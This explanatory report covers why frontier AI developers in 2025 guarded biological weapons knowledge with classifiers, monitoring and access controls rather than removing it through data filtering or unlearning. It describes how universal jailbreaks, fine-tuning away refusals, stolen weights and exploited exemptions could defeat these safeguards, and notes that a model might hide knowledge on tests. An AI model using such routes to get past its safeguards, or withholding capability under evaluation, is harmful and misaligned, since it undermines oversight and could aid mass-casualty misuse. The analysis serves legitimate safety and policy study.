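# Why frontier AI developers chose deployment classifiers over removing biological weapons knowledge from their models

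## What is the difference between guarding a capability and removing it?

Large language models are AI systems that companies train on enormous quantities of text, including a good deal of biology. The most advanced, called frontier models, can explain a virology paper or suggest why a laboratory procedure keeps failing. Many researchers and students want this help, but some of it would also help someone trying to make a biological weapon.

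A developer worried that someone will use its model to make biological weapons has two options. It can leave the knowledge in the model and put barriers between that knowledge and the user. Or it can make the model unable to help, either by controlling what the model learns from or by changing the model afterwards, which is called designed inability. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released a model that they could not show to be below their own danger threshold for helping novices make biological weapons, and all three chose barriers.

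### One question on its way through a model

Suppose a person with a science degree and bad intentions asks a chatbot why one step in producing a dangerous pathogen keeps failing. The developer can affect the answer at five points, and the earliest comes long before the person types the question.

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the developer adjusts the weights until the model is good at predicting vast amounts of text. The model gets most of its knowledge of pathogens at this stage, so the developer can remove documents on the dangerous subject beforehand, which is called pretraining data filtering. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a catalogue from an industry body to which all three companies belong, describes several ways to do this. The crudest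 is to remove every document that contains a term on a keyword list. Finer filters use a machine-learning model to detect subtler signs that a text could teach something harmful. With any filter, the developer has to decide what to do with documents that are equally useful for vaccine research and weapons. The Frontier Model Forum also points out that a model may piece together a dangerous ability from harmless-looking documents that were not removed.

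After pretraining, a developer can try unlearning, which means altering the trained weights to remove knowledge the model already has. One method is to fine-tune the model, or train it a little more, on material that should overwrite the unwanted knowledge and leave the rest intact. Another changes how the model internally stores or retrieves the information. Unlearning avoids the need to train a new model from scratch, but someone else may be able to undo the change with fairly modest effort.

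Refusal training teaches a model when to decline a request but leaves its knowledge in place. It is easy to mistake for removal because both change the model's weights. The developer shows the model examples of requests and good replies, including refusals to help with weapons, or rewards it for replies that human raters prefer. According to the Forum, targeted fine-tuning can undo this training.

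Now the person types the question. A deployment classifier, which is a separate AI model, reads the user's input and the main model's output and blocks whatever it judges dangerous. There is a fairly full account of how one company builds its classifiers in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Staff first write a "constitution", which sorts uses of the model into prohibited ones, clearly permissible ones, and ones that could be fine but touch on the threats in question. They generate artificial prompts and answers of each sort, and then fine-tune a language model on them so that it blocks harmful exchanges and lets permitted ones through. All this happens while the conversation is running. Slower monitors go over the traffic afterwards. These perform better, since nobody is waiting for a reply, but they can't stop an answer that has already gone out. Classifiers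 also make mistakes in the other direction, and a legitimate request that a classifier blocks is a false positive. (The same term covers a harmless document that a data filter throws out.)

Access controls are the rules on who may use the model and on what terms. A developer can loosen them as well as tighten them. Anthropic, for example, lets organisations apply for exemptions from some of the classifiers' blocks. Before granting an exemption, it checks that the organisation is legitimate, meets a basic security standard and has followed its usage rules. It keeps monitoring exempt organisations and can switch the classifiers back on.

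Filtering and unlearning remove the capability from the model, while refusal training, classifiers and access controls leave it in place and try to control who can use it.

### How much help is too much?

In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had a capability threshold for biological weapons, a level of dangerous ability at which the company had committed in advance to stronger protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) calls its threshold CBRN-3 (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the High level for biological and chemical capability. Google DeepMind's threshold is CBRN Uplift Level 1, as spelled out in Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), where "uplift" means the extra ability a person gains from using the model. It is one of the levels at which, according to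 Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), a model without additional protections could pose severe risk.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model's help amounts to | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: CBRN-3 | People "with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree | It can "significantly help" them make or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them | Online resources as of 2023 |
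| OpenAI: High | "Novice" actors, meaning "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| Google: CBRN Uplift Level 1 | "A low-resourced actor" | Significant assistance with dual-use scientific protocols, giving "a substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event" | Not using generative AI |

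OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds concern people who lack the expertise that weapon-making normally takes, while Google's concerns people who lack the resources. A trained biologist working alone with little money therefore seems to fit Google's wording better than Anthropic's. Anthropic and OpenAI have separate, higher thresholds for models that could help experts or state programmes.

The baseline in the last column of the table affects whether a model crosses the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* gives Anthropic's baseline, along with the assumption that the attacker has funding and up to a year but starts with no specialist training. If the comparison year stays fixed while free tools improve, a new model can cross the threshold while offering little that people could not already get elsewhere. This is partly intentional, because with a moving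 baseline each new model might look like a small step over the last one, and the steps would add up without anybody raising an alarm. The Frontier Model Forum thinks a fixed year may prove too rigid in the long run, and treats the right baseline as an open question.

None of the three wordings puts a number on "significantly" or "meaningful" either, so the companies have to use judgement, and two of them could reach different conclusions from the same test results. In July 2026, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) were still arguing, in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, that developers and policymakers need methods for telling whether a model gives a non-expert materially more help than public tools do.

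Two of the companies have also reworded their thresholds. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the novice-level threshold covers only chemical and biological weapons, and only those with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) extends Uplift Level 1 to "low to medium resourced actors", and the level depends on whether their uplift adds to the expected harm at a severe scale. The companies made their 2025 decisions under the earlier wording.

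A model can cross one of these thresholds without enabling a novice to build a weapon, because information may not be enough for someone without a laboratory or a way to get the materials. The Forum would therefore use the thresholds mainly to decide when to assess further or add safeguards.

### Two arguments for releasing a model

A developer that wants to release a model has to argue that it is acceptably safe, and Google now sets out two ways to do so. The inability argument is that the model cannot help users cause severe harm. Google accepts the risk from a model that has reached none of its thresholds because the model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute much to such harm. The safeguards argument is that the model could help, but safeguards prevent users from getting that help. Google may release a model that has reached a misuse threshold if protections bring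 the remaining risk down to an acceptable level and the weights are adequately secure.

Up to 2025, developers relied almost entirely on the inability argument, which holds that a model is safe to deploy because it lacks dangerous capabilities. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that "our models' own limitations have given us confidence" that they were safe to deploy, and that it expected this to change soon.

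The inability argument is simple to state and hard to prove. Under its 2025 policy Anthropic had to do four things to make it:

- map the likely routes to harm, and make a compelling case that it was not leaving a substantial one untested;
- run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills;
- show that its researchers could not draw those skills out even with the resources of a realistic attacker;
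- forecast, informally, whether better techniques would change the result before the next round of testing.

Most of the difficulty is in the third item, which the field calls elicitation. A model trained to refuse will appear to lack the knowledge being tested, so Anthropic tests versions without the safety training and fine-tunes them, at the least, to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible. OpenAI likewise tests a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds.

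The easiest tests to run are multiple-choice. The best known in this area is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), released in 2024, which tests related knowledge as a stand-in for the knowledge that weapons work would need. Google ran its biology and chemistry sets on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, and explained that it uses tests of this kind because what they cover is "necessary, but not sufficient" for causing severe harm. A low score is therefore decent evidence that a model lacks the capability, provided it isn't withholding answers it knows. A high score is much weaker evidence that a model has the capability, because someone can pass a written exam on laboratory work and still be bad at doing it, and coaching a novice through months of that work is harder still.

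One good demonstration refutes the inability argument. If an outside team fine-tunes the model or gives it better tools, and the model then guides novices through the hard steps, earlier failures to get that result count for little. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on a model's real-world capability. The argument therefore weakens as models improve, because a tester who finds nothing has to show that nobody else will find anything either.

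Anthropic adopted a rule that if it could not show that a model was below the threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. The company foresaw that it might spend a substantial period with models that it could not clear, even though they had not been shown to be close to the threshold. So a developer can lose the argument that its model is safe because it lacks the capability, even if nobody has shown that the model is dangerous.

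The developer then needs the safeguards argument, which requires different evidence because it concerns how a whole system holds up against people who attack it. Anthropic's 2025 policy required several layers of defence, so that one could catch what another missed. It required red-teaming, in which people attack the system on the developer's behalf, to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get seriously dangerous help "consistently". The company also had to show that it could find and fix breaches quickly, and to state beforehand what evidence would indicate that the system was working within the accepted risk. OpenAI divides the safeguards argument into three claims, any of which may cover a given route to harm: users can't elicit the capability, monitors will stop them before they get far enough to cause harm, or the people with access won't misuse it.

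A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to set aside its restrictions. A universal jailbreak gets past a system's safeguards, including its classifiers, on most questions in a domain. Anthropic aims its defences at universal jailbreaks because it reasons that making a weapon is slow and often fails, so an attacker needs help repeatedly over a long time. A jailbreak that yields one answer, perhaps one that is in a textbook anyway, is of little use to that attacker, and so is one that works on every question but impairs the model too much to be useful. By this standard, a single leaked answer does not refute the argument for safeguards, but a reliable universal jailbreak that leaves the model's abilities intact would, if attackers could find it and use it for long enough before the developer blocked it.

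The argument would also fail if the model's weights were stolen. Classifiers run on the developer's computers, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without the classifiers and fine-tune the refusals away. This is why all three companies pair their thresholds with security requirements. The argument also applies poorly to open-weight models, because anyone can download and alter their weights. Anthropic conceded that its red-teaming standard might be "difficult or impossible" to meet for a model whose weights were public.

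It is less clear whether removal belongs to the inability argument or the safeguards argument. The Frontier Model Forum classes data filtering and unlearning as "capability limitation", which sounds like inability. OpenAI lists both as safeguards, alongside refusal training, to support the claim that users can't elicit the capability. Either can be right, depending on how well the removal works. If a developer filters its data and the finished model stays below the threshold even after testers fine-tune it and try hard to elicit the capability, the developer can again argue that the model lacks the capability, and could do without classifiers for that threat. If the testers recover the knowledge, the filtering has at best added another layer to the safeguards, and the developer still has to build the classifiers.

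## What did Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do in 2025?

Between late May and early August 2025, all three companies stopped relying on the argument that their models weren't capable enough to help someone build a biological weapon, although none of them announced that its model could help a novice do so.

### Claude Opus 4, 22 May

Anthropic released two models that day, Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. Its policy groups protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic had released every earlier Claude model under ASL-2, which includes training the model to refuse dangerous requests and defending the weights against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 requires much stronger protections of both kinds. Anthropic kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 but released Opus 4 under ASL-3. Both models took the same tests, so their scores give a fair idea of where Anthropic set the threshold for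 ASL-3.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 contains most of the scores. Most of the company's tests could only rule danger out. To show that a model has crossed the threshold, Anthropic needs harder tests, usually with human participants, in which the model succeeds reliably. Opus 4 performed too well for Anthropic to rule out that it had crossed the threshold, but the tests did not show that it had.

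In the most direct test, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had either Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 without safeguards. Deloitte, a consultancy with biosecurity specialists on its staff, graded the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% (1.70 times as high) and the Opus 4 group 63% (2.53 times as high).

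Anthropic concluded that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that an uplift of five times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 times was below the lower limit, but Anthropic decided it was too close to count as a pass. With groups this small, that seems right. The Opus 4 average had a margin of 13 points either way, and at the top of that range the uplift would have been just over three times. On the other hand, every participant made critical mistakes.

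In two other tests, the models worked alone on long, multi-step virology assignments. A score below 0.5 would clear a model, and a score above 0.8 would count as evidence that it had crossed the threshold. Given five attempts, Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one assignment and 0.72 on the other. Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.635, both in the middle range, where Anthropic's rules call for further evaluation. Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4 after considering all its results together. The cut-offs alone didn't decide the outcome for either model, so both decisions required judgement.

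Deloitte's specialists also spent three days questioning the models as an attacker might. They reported substantially more risk from Opus 4 in some parts of the process, and several outside testers told Anthropic that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. But on a set of 33 questions about biological weapons, Opus 4 beat human experts on 17, one fewer than the previous model and far short of the 27 that would have caused concern. Anthropic has little faith in this test because it depends on human graders. In Deloitte's sessions, Opus 4 also made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

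Anthropic's testers collected the highest score any version of the model had reached during training. A separate internal team criticised their report, and the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. They did conclude that Opus 4 was well below the next threshold, which concerns help for state weapons programmes, so for that threat Anthropic still argued that the model was not capable enough to be dangerous.

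Anthropic had not established whether Opus 4 had crossed the novice threshold, so it called the move to ASL-3 precautionary and provisional. It said it acted early because it wanted the protections ready before a model definitely needed them, and because it expected the first version to have faults and wanted to start fixing them. It had been preparing since the launch of its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was below the threshold but had begun to improve on weapons-related tests. It also kept the option of returning to ASL-2 if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

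The list of what Anthropic added to the refusal training is in Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025):

- real-time classifiers, which at first covered only biological weapons;
- slower, more powerful classifiers that search past conversations for signs of jailbreaks;
- manual vetting of users who have a legitimate need to work without the real-time classifiers;
- bounties of $1,500 to $26,000 for researchers who report universal jailbreaks;
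- contractors who watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked credentials;
- a plan for repairing the defences when somebody gets past them.

Anthropic also put in place more than 100 security controls to keep the model weights from being stolen. One of them limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out, which would give the security team a better chance of noticing.

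Anthropic's policy requires ASL-3 protections to make a model "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" its dangerous capabilities. The company took this to mean that it should find the most likely routes to a weapon and put significant obstacles in them. It rejected stricter readings, under which it would have to guard against every route or stop every attack, and argued that nobody has the real-world statistics to set a numerical target. This interpretation is convenient for Anthropic, but no set of classifiers could meet the stricter readings, since the company itself expected people to keep finding jailbreaks.

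Anthropic was mainly concerned with an attacker who needs dozens of answers over weeks or months and gets them with a universal jailbreak that someone else has published. It thought attackers were unlikely to devise such a jailbreak themselves, exploit a vetted user's exemption, or steal the weights. It admitted that its protection was weaker against someone who needs only a little help. That person might get a good plan from the model in one sitting and follow it for months without asking more. Anthropic thought this was less likely than prolonged questioning, but didn't claim to be confident.

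Anthropic planned this design before it had the worrying test results. Anthropic (2023) logs changes to its scaling policy, and an entry from October 2024, seven months before the launch, describes four planned layers: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring, and a procedure for detecting and responding to jailbreaks. All four operate once people are using a model. When the test results came in, Anthropic already had classifiers available, whereas filtering the training data would have meant training a new model from the beginning.

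### OpenAI, June to August

On 18 June 2025, OpenAI published *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, in which it said it expected its upcoming models to reach the High level in biology. It gave no test scores with this forecast. OpenAI conceded that its assessments rest on hard-to-test assumptions about how people would make biological weapons, and that it can't predict real-world misuse from them with any certainty. It still chose to prepare in advance because it did not think it acceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how much protection was enough. Under its own framework, it could not release a High model until it was confident that it had sufficiently reduced the risk.

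OpenAI had already put early versions of the protections on models it still judged to be below High, including o3, its leading reasoning model that spring. It used the experience to improve its detection systems and fix problems in how human reviewers handled the cases they received.

OpenAI's first protection is to train its models to refuse requests that are plainly about weapons. When a request could serve either medicine or weapons, such as a question about virology experiments or genetic engineering, it trains them to answer in general terms, without step-by-step instructions or help with failed laboratory work. The reasoning is that general answers are useful to experts but not to novices. OpenAI says it deliberately errs on the side of caution for the general public. Its training restricts more than Anthropic's classifiers, which Anthropic described as blocking a narrow class of information,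 so a biologist with an innocent question about a failed experiment would get less help from OpenAI's models.

Monitors also run on every product that uses OpenAI's frontier models. When a reply looks unsafe, they block it and trigger an automated review, which can pass the case on to a person. OpenAI can suspend the user's account, investigate further and, in the worst cases, inform the police. OpenAI also lists controls on access to the weights.

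OpenAI also said that its safeguards were difficult to test, because most people who are good at breaking through a model's defences can't tell whether the biology they get out of it is dangerous, and most biologists have little experience of doing this. The company hired both kinds of tester and put them in mixed teams for the most sophisticated exercises.

On 17 July, within a month of the forecast, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent and treated it as High in biology. The system browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer for the user. OpenAI treated GPT-5 the same way in August. It made both decisions as a precaution, without definitive evidence that either model could give a novice that much help.

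### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, 1 August

Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think works through several lines of thought at once before it answers. Google gave it a full set of safety tests because its abilities differed so much from those of earlier Gemini 2.5 models. The tests include an alert threshold, which a model is meant to reach before it reaches the capability level of concern. Google concluded that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for CBRN Uplift Level 1, but that Google needed more study to determine whether the model had reached the level itself.

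The model's multiple-choice scores were higher than those of any earlier Gemini model, but Google says it based its conclusion mainly on an exercise with experts and on the model's general capabilities. Eight of its own experts and seven from outside worked through attack scenarios as if they had few resources. Google then asked them how much the model would improve an attacker's chances and how much time it would save. Their estimates of how likely an attack was to succeed without the model varied, but they judged that the model gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process. Google did not publish the estimates, so outsiders cannot check how close they were to the threshold.

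Independent testers were more reserved. They reported in interim results that Deep Think was better at planning and that some of its technical help was specific enough to act on. But it varied from one answer to the next, and only an expert would spot some of its errors. These flaws are an obstacle for the low-resourced attacker in Google's definition, who may not have an expert to ask.

Google ran these tests without the protections it later added. It calls the main ones "model-level and system-level interventions" and says it can update them rapidly, but explains only that they keep the model from giving dangerous replies while affecting harmless ones as little as possible. It doesn't call them classifiers, though it lists product-level "safety filtering" among its general safety measures. Readers have to infer how Google's protections work, whereas Anthropic explained how it built its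 own.

It combines them with rate limits, which cap how much one person can ask. A cap slows down anyone trying to extract the information piece by piece and gives the monitors more chances to notice. An automated system flags suspicious conversations after the fact, and then people, including weapons specialists, read them. These reviewers can have an abusive account limited or disabled. Before the launch, staff wrote an internal safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, and an internal council reviewed it.

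### How the three responses compare

| | Anthropic: Claude Opus 4 | OpenAI: ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 | Google: Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why it acted | Results near or past its cut-offs in the human trial and virology tasks; specialists' reports | June forecast that coming models would reach High | Alert threshold reached, mainly on experts' judgement |
| Official position | Threshold not ruled out | High, as a precaution | Threshold not ruled out |
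| Blocking during the conversation | Classifiers on inputs and outputs | Monitors that block unsafe replies | Unspecified interventions |
| Review afterwards | More powerful classifiers | Automated review, then people if needed | Automated flagging, then people |
| Action against users | Can restore classifiers for exempt users | Suspension; police in the worst cases | Limiting or disabling accounts |
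| Rate limits | None listed | None listed | Yes |
| Exemptions for vetted users | Yes | Planned | None listed |

Anthropic published enough for outsiders to dispute its decision. They could argue that the company was too cautious, since the uplift was 2.53 against a limit of 2.8, or that it wasn't cautious enough, given Sonnet 4's virology scores. Google's card gives the reasoning but omits the numbers behind its most important part, and OpenAI's June statement has no results.

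Anthropic and Google each found that a model helped a great deal with some steps and failed at others. These results were hard to judge against a threshold that concerns the whole job. If one failed step is enough to stop a novice, help with the rest may not matter much. But a persistent attacker could look elsewhere for the missing step, and the next model might supply it. Neither company could say which of these was closer to the truth, so it was sensible to treat the model as dangerous, and fairly easy for a company that had its classifiers ready.

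Both companies also assumed that an attacker would need several sessions. If one were enough, monitoring after the fact would do little beyond identifying the user.

### Did any of them filter the training data as well?

OpenAI did remove some weapons-related material from its training data. When it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025, it said that it had filtered CBRN material out of their pretraining data with filters it had already used for GPT-4o. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is not an open-weight model, so OpenAI had filtered this material more than a year before the 2025 launches, for a model that it could also guard in other ways.

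OpenAI already had CBRN filters when it predicted in its June statement that its next models would reach the High threshold. The statement didn't mention them, either as a protection or as a reason a model might stay below the threshold. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI saw filtering as useful but not enough to justify a release by itself. Filtering mattered more for gpt-oss, because OpenAI's monitors don't cover copies of the model that other people run from the released weights.

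It is less clear whether Anthropic filtered biological weapons data. Its account of how it trained Opus 4 mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods", including deduplication (removing repeated text) and classification. Classification could mean sorting documents by quality, subject or danger, and the company doesn't specify which. Its list of ASL-3 safeguards doesn't include data filtering. An online commenter has claimed that Anthropic filtered some CBRN data for Opus 4 to try to keep the model below the threshold, but that this didn't bring it conclusively below. The commenter gave no source, and neither the training account nor the safeguards plan confirms the claim. If it is true, Anthropic turned to classifiers at least partly because filtering had fallen short on the same model, which would make its choice easier to defend.

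Three months after the launch, Anthropic researchers reported an experiment with the method in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). They compared several ways of identifying CBRN content. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions on what to flag, did best on a set of artificial test documents, but it was too expensive to run over an entire pretraining collection. The researchers instead used a much smaller model, fine-tuned by the same general method as the classifiers used to safeguard Opus 4. It scored every document for harmfulness, and they removed those above a cut-off.

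Then they trained pairs of models from scratch, one on the filtered collection and the other on an unfiltered collection with the same number of documents. On WMDP, the multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge, the unfiltered model got 33.7% of the questions right and the filtered one 30.8%. Random guessing would get 25%, so filtering shrank the model's lead over guessing from 8.7 points to 5.8, which the researchers describe as a 33% reduction. They found no significant drop in general knowledge, science questions, coding or prose.

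These were medium-sized models, and even the unfiltered one scored barely above chance, so the experiment can't show whether the same filter would have brought a model as capable as Opus 4 below CBRN-3. The researchers present the work as research and do not claim that Anthropic applied the filter to any Claude model it released.

Google lists "dataset filtering" and "conditional pre-training" among the general safety measures in its model card for Deep Think, in the part that covers topics such as hate speech, child safety and medical misinformation. Google doesn't connect either measure to CBRN, and all the measures for preventing misuse in the separate CBRN part apply after training. Some of the filtered material may have concerned weapons, since the general policies also cover instructions for causing real-world harm, but there is no way to tell how much.

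Conditional pre-training would not count as removal. Chen and colleagues describe a technique of this kind in which the developer labels the training documents, for instance by quality, and can later use the labels to steer what the model writes. The model still learns from the labelled documents, so a jailbreak might draw the knowledge out.

In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all relied on refusals, blocking and monitoring to justify releasing models that might be over the threshold. None argued that it had removed the knowledge, although OpenAI filtered the training data for some models, and Anthropic and Google may have filtered out some weapons material too.

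### What happened in 2026

Anthropic kept its May 2025 approach in 2026. On 24 February 2026 it replaced its scaling policy with a full rewrite, under which it says it publishes regular reports on the risk from all its deployed models. The first, *Risk Report* (2026), covers Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, which had high levels of knowledge in biology and chemistry. The protections were much the same as before: real-time classifiers, bounties for jailbreaks, vetting of exempt users, searches for jailbreaks in circulation, and security for the model weights. Anthropic judged the remaining risk of someone using its models to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon to be "very low but not negligible".

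Classifiers, at first a provisional step for one model, had become a normal condition of release. Anthropic used them on every Claude model it considered more capable than Claude Sonnet 4, which it had cleared nine months earlier despite those middling virology scores and still offered under ASL-2 alone.

Anthropic still used the inability argument for a separate, higher threshold, which covers new kinds of chemical and biological weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 did. It judged that Opus 4.6 could not meaningfully help well-resourced groups with these weapons or enable novices to develop them. Its only listed protection against this threat was to keep checking its models' capabilities. It rated the risk as low, but with substantial uncertainty. It mentioned classifiers and the other existing methods as possible protections for when the checks no longer reassure it. In May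 2026 it revised this threshold to match the threat more closely.

Google's 2026 framework leaves room for the safeguards argument too.

Anthropic's public description of its training data hardly changed between Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which it released in September 2026. In both, Anthropic mentions several data cleaning and filtering methods but does not say whether it aims any of the filtering at weapons.

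## What reasons have the developers given, and what have they left unsaid?

When Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released their models in 2025, none explained why it had not relied on removing the dangerous knowledge. The fullest explanation so far comes from a post on X by Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic. The post was circulating by early February 2026, more than eight months after the launch of Claude Opus 4. Google DeepMind researchers had written about the drawbacks of removal before their company's launch, but only in general terms. OpenAI has published one experiment with discouraging results, but no explanation.

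### Anthropic

Wei begins by conceding that filtering has a real attraction. If a model knew very little about a dangerous topic, Anthropic wouldn't have to worry about jailbreaks or stolen weights, and he says other approaches can rarely offer that. Anthropic looked into filtering for chemical and biological weapons and decided against it. His argument has four steps:

1. Narrow filtering did little. Anthropic tried removing only very specific information, such as material directly about chemical and biological weapons, and this had "relatively small effects" on what the models could do in those fields.
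2. Tools will weaken filtering further. Wei expects models to do more of their own research and to depend less on what they learned in training. Anthropic "tried to filter this kind of data as well", but that didn't give it enough assurance against misuse.
3. Broad filtering would cost too much science. The results were mixed. Wei thinks more research could have improved them, but probably only by removing a very broad set of biology and chemistry, which would make the models much less useful to scientists. It isn't clear to Anthropic that the reduction in risk would be worth the loss.
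4. Classifiers adapt more easily. Wei says they defend well against misuse, can cover other kinds of threat, and are easy to update when someone finds a new jailbreak.

He limits the argument to chemistry and biology, and wouldn't rule out filtering for subjects with little legitimate use.

Wei gives no data. He doesn't say how big the models were, how the filter picked documents, whether Anthropic replaced what it removed with harmless biology, or whether it tested the models with written questions or practical tasks. Without those details, nobody outside the company can tell whether filtering itself failed or Anthropic did it poorly. The second step is mostly a forecast, and "this kind of data" could mean either the examples that teach a model to do research or the pages that a search returns. The third step depends on a value judgement about how much risk the scientific benefit justifies,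 and people who agreed on every measurement could still disagree.

The point about tools is still serious, because a model that can search the web can read a paper that the developer kept out of its training data. To prevent that, the developer needs something that monitors the conversation, as a classifier does. Anthropic would therefore still need classifiers if it filtered its training data, but this is only an argument against using filtering alone. Wei complains that filtering didn't give enough assurance, but Anthropic doesn't expect its classifiers to give enough assurance alone either, since it backs them up with other layers.

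Wei's account also seems to clash with the filtering experiment that Anthropic researchers published in August 2025. The two may be compatible, because the experiment's drop of 2.9 percentage points on WMDP is arguably a small effect. Wei doesn't mention the experiment, so it isn't clear whether he had it in mind.

Wei also doesn't say when Anthropic did its filtering research. By October 2024 the company had already planned the layers of protection it used for Opus 4. If the research came later, his reasons explain why Anthropic stayed with classifiers but not why it first chose them. Wei is well placed to know, but an employee's post doesn't have the authority of a company policy or a launch report.

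Anthropic gave some of these reasons publicly before or at the launch. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, the software developer Simon Willison quotes the paper that introduced the method, in which the company's researchers wrote that it let them "rapidly adapt to new threat models" by editing the written rules from which they train the classifiers. Anthropic cited that paper in its May 2025 launch report, so the adaptability argument is at least as old as the decision. In the same report, Anthropic explained that it was exempting vetted users from some blocks because "blanket restrictions" might hinder legitimate work. It was discussing access rules, but the concern applies even more to removal, because an exemption can't give a scientist knowledge that the model never learned.

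Anthropic gave a further reason in a later post, *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*. In it, the company calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities. A developer that wanted one version for a vetted biosecurity laboratory and another for the public would have to train two models, which Anthropic considers prohibitively expensive for frontier models. Since this is the company's own statement, it carries more weight than Wei's post. But Anthropic was introducing an experimental method meant to solve this problem, so it had a reason to emphasize the problem.

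In the same post, Anthropic concedes that controlling what a model knows would protect against misuse more robustly than refusals and classifiers. Anthropic assumes that filtering works and objects to its inflexibility, whereas Wei says that filtering protects too little unless the developer filters a great deal. Both objections could be right if narrow filters are too weak and broad ones are too crude.

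### Google DeepMind

Google's nearest equivalent, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah et al., 2025), predates its decision. It was published in April 2025, four months before the launch of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, and sets out how a developer might prevent severe harm from very capable AI. Shah and colleagues call removal "capability suppression" and set the demanding standard that restoring a capability should take about as many resources as creating it in a model that never had it.

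They call filtering the most intuitive method, but point out that the developer has to classify every piece of training data as harmful or harmless. This is expensive, and they expect some labels to be wrong. They also report that researchers dispute whether any published unlearning method truly removes knowledge from a model's weights.

Shah and colleagues still think that even partial suppression would reduce risk if it made the capability harder to restore, particularly in models whose weights the developer doesn't release. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think is such a model, so their argument supports using unlearning on it, at least as an extra layer of protection. Google doesn't mention in the model card that it did so.

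Like Wei, they also worry about science, because unlearning every dual-use capability, meaning one that serves both good and harmful ends, could make a model useless to legitimate researchers. They describe two ways to avoid this. A developer could offer the public a version without the capability and give vetted users the full version through a separate, secured service. Or it could let everyone use the full model and check a user's permission only when a conversation reaches dual-use material, which would give more people the better model. Google's approach with Deep Think is closer to the second option, although Google lists no exemptions for vetted users.

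They rate probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity as it works, as the most adaptable. Probes are cheap, easy to retrain, and easy to make stricter or more lenient after launch. Classifiers built from language models, like Anthropic's, are "slower to develop and adjust" than probes and somewhat more expensive to run. Wei's claim that classifiers are easy to update is therefore plausible if the alternative is training a new model, but less so if it is another kind of monitor.

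The paper sets out a general research strategy and doesn't discuss the Deep Think release. Google's model card doesn't explain why the company left the knowledge in. It is reasonable to suppose that Google's decision-makers shared these researchers' doubts about removal, but that is an inference.

### OpenAI

OpenAI has not explained why it didn't rely on removal for ChatGPT agent or GPT-5. It comes closest to stating a principle in the change log of its April 2025 framework, where it wrote that "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability". In its announcement of the framework, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI wrote that safety would increasingly depend on "having the right real-world safeguards in place". Both remarks express a preference for guarding capabilities over removing them, but OpenAI doesn't claim in either that removal fails.

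In its June 2025 statement, OpenAI said it wants models that are good at biology because it hopes they will speed up drug discovery, help design vaccines and find treatments for rare diseases. The skills this takes, such as predicting chemical reactions and guiding laboratory experiments, could also help someone make a weapon. This is a good argument against removing all biology knowledge, but it leaves open whether OpenAI could have removed a narrower part of it, which the company didn't discuss.

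The one piece of evidence OpenAI has published comes from work on gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI reused its CBRN filters and also cut several biology-related datasets to about half their size. The researchers compared the larger gpt-oss model with OpenAI's o4-mini, which is about as good on general tests but was trained without these cuts. They gave o4-mini the same extra training against refusing, so that refusals wouldn't hide its knowledge.

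If filtering biology data out of gpt-oss's training had worked, o4-mini should have done better on biology, but the two models scored similarly. Wallace and colleagues concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins". They suggested that, on the positive side, an attacker might not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on the missing biology.

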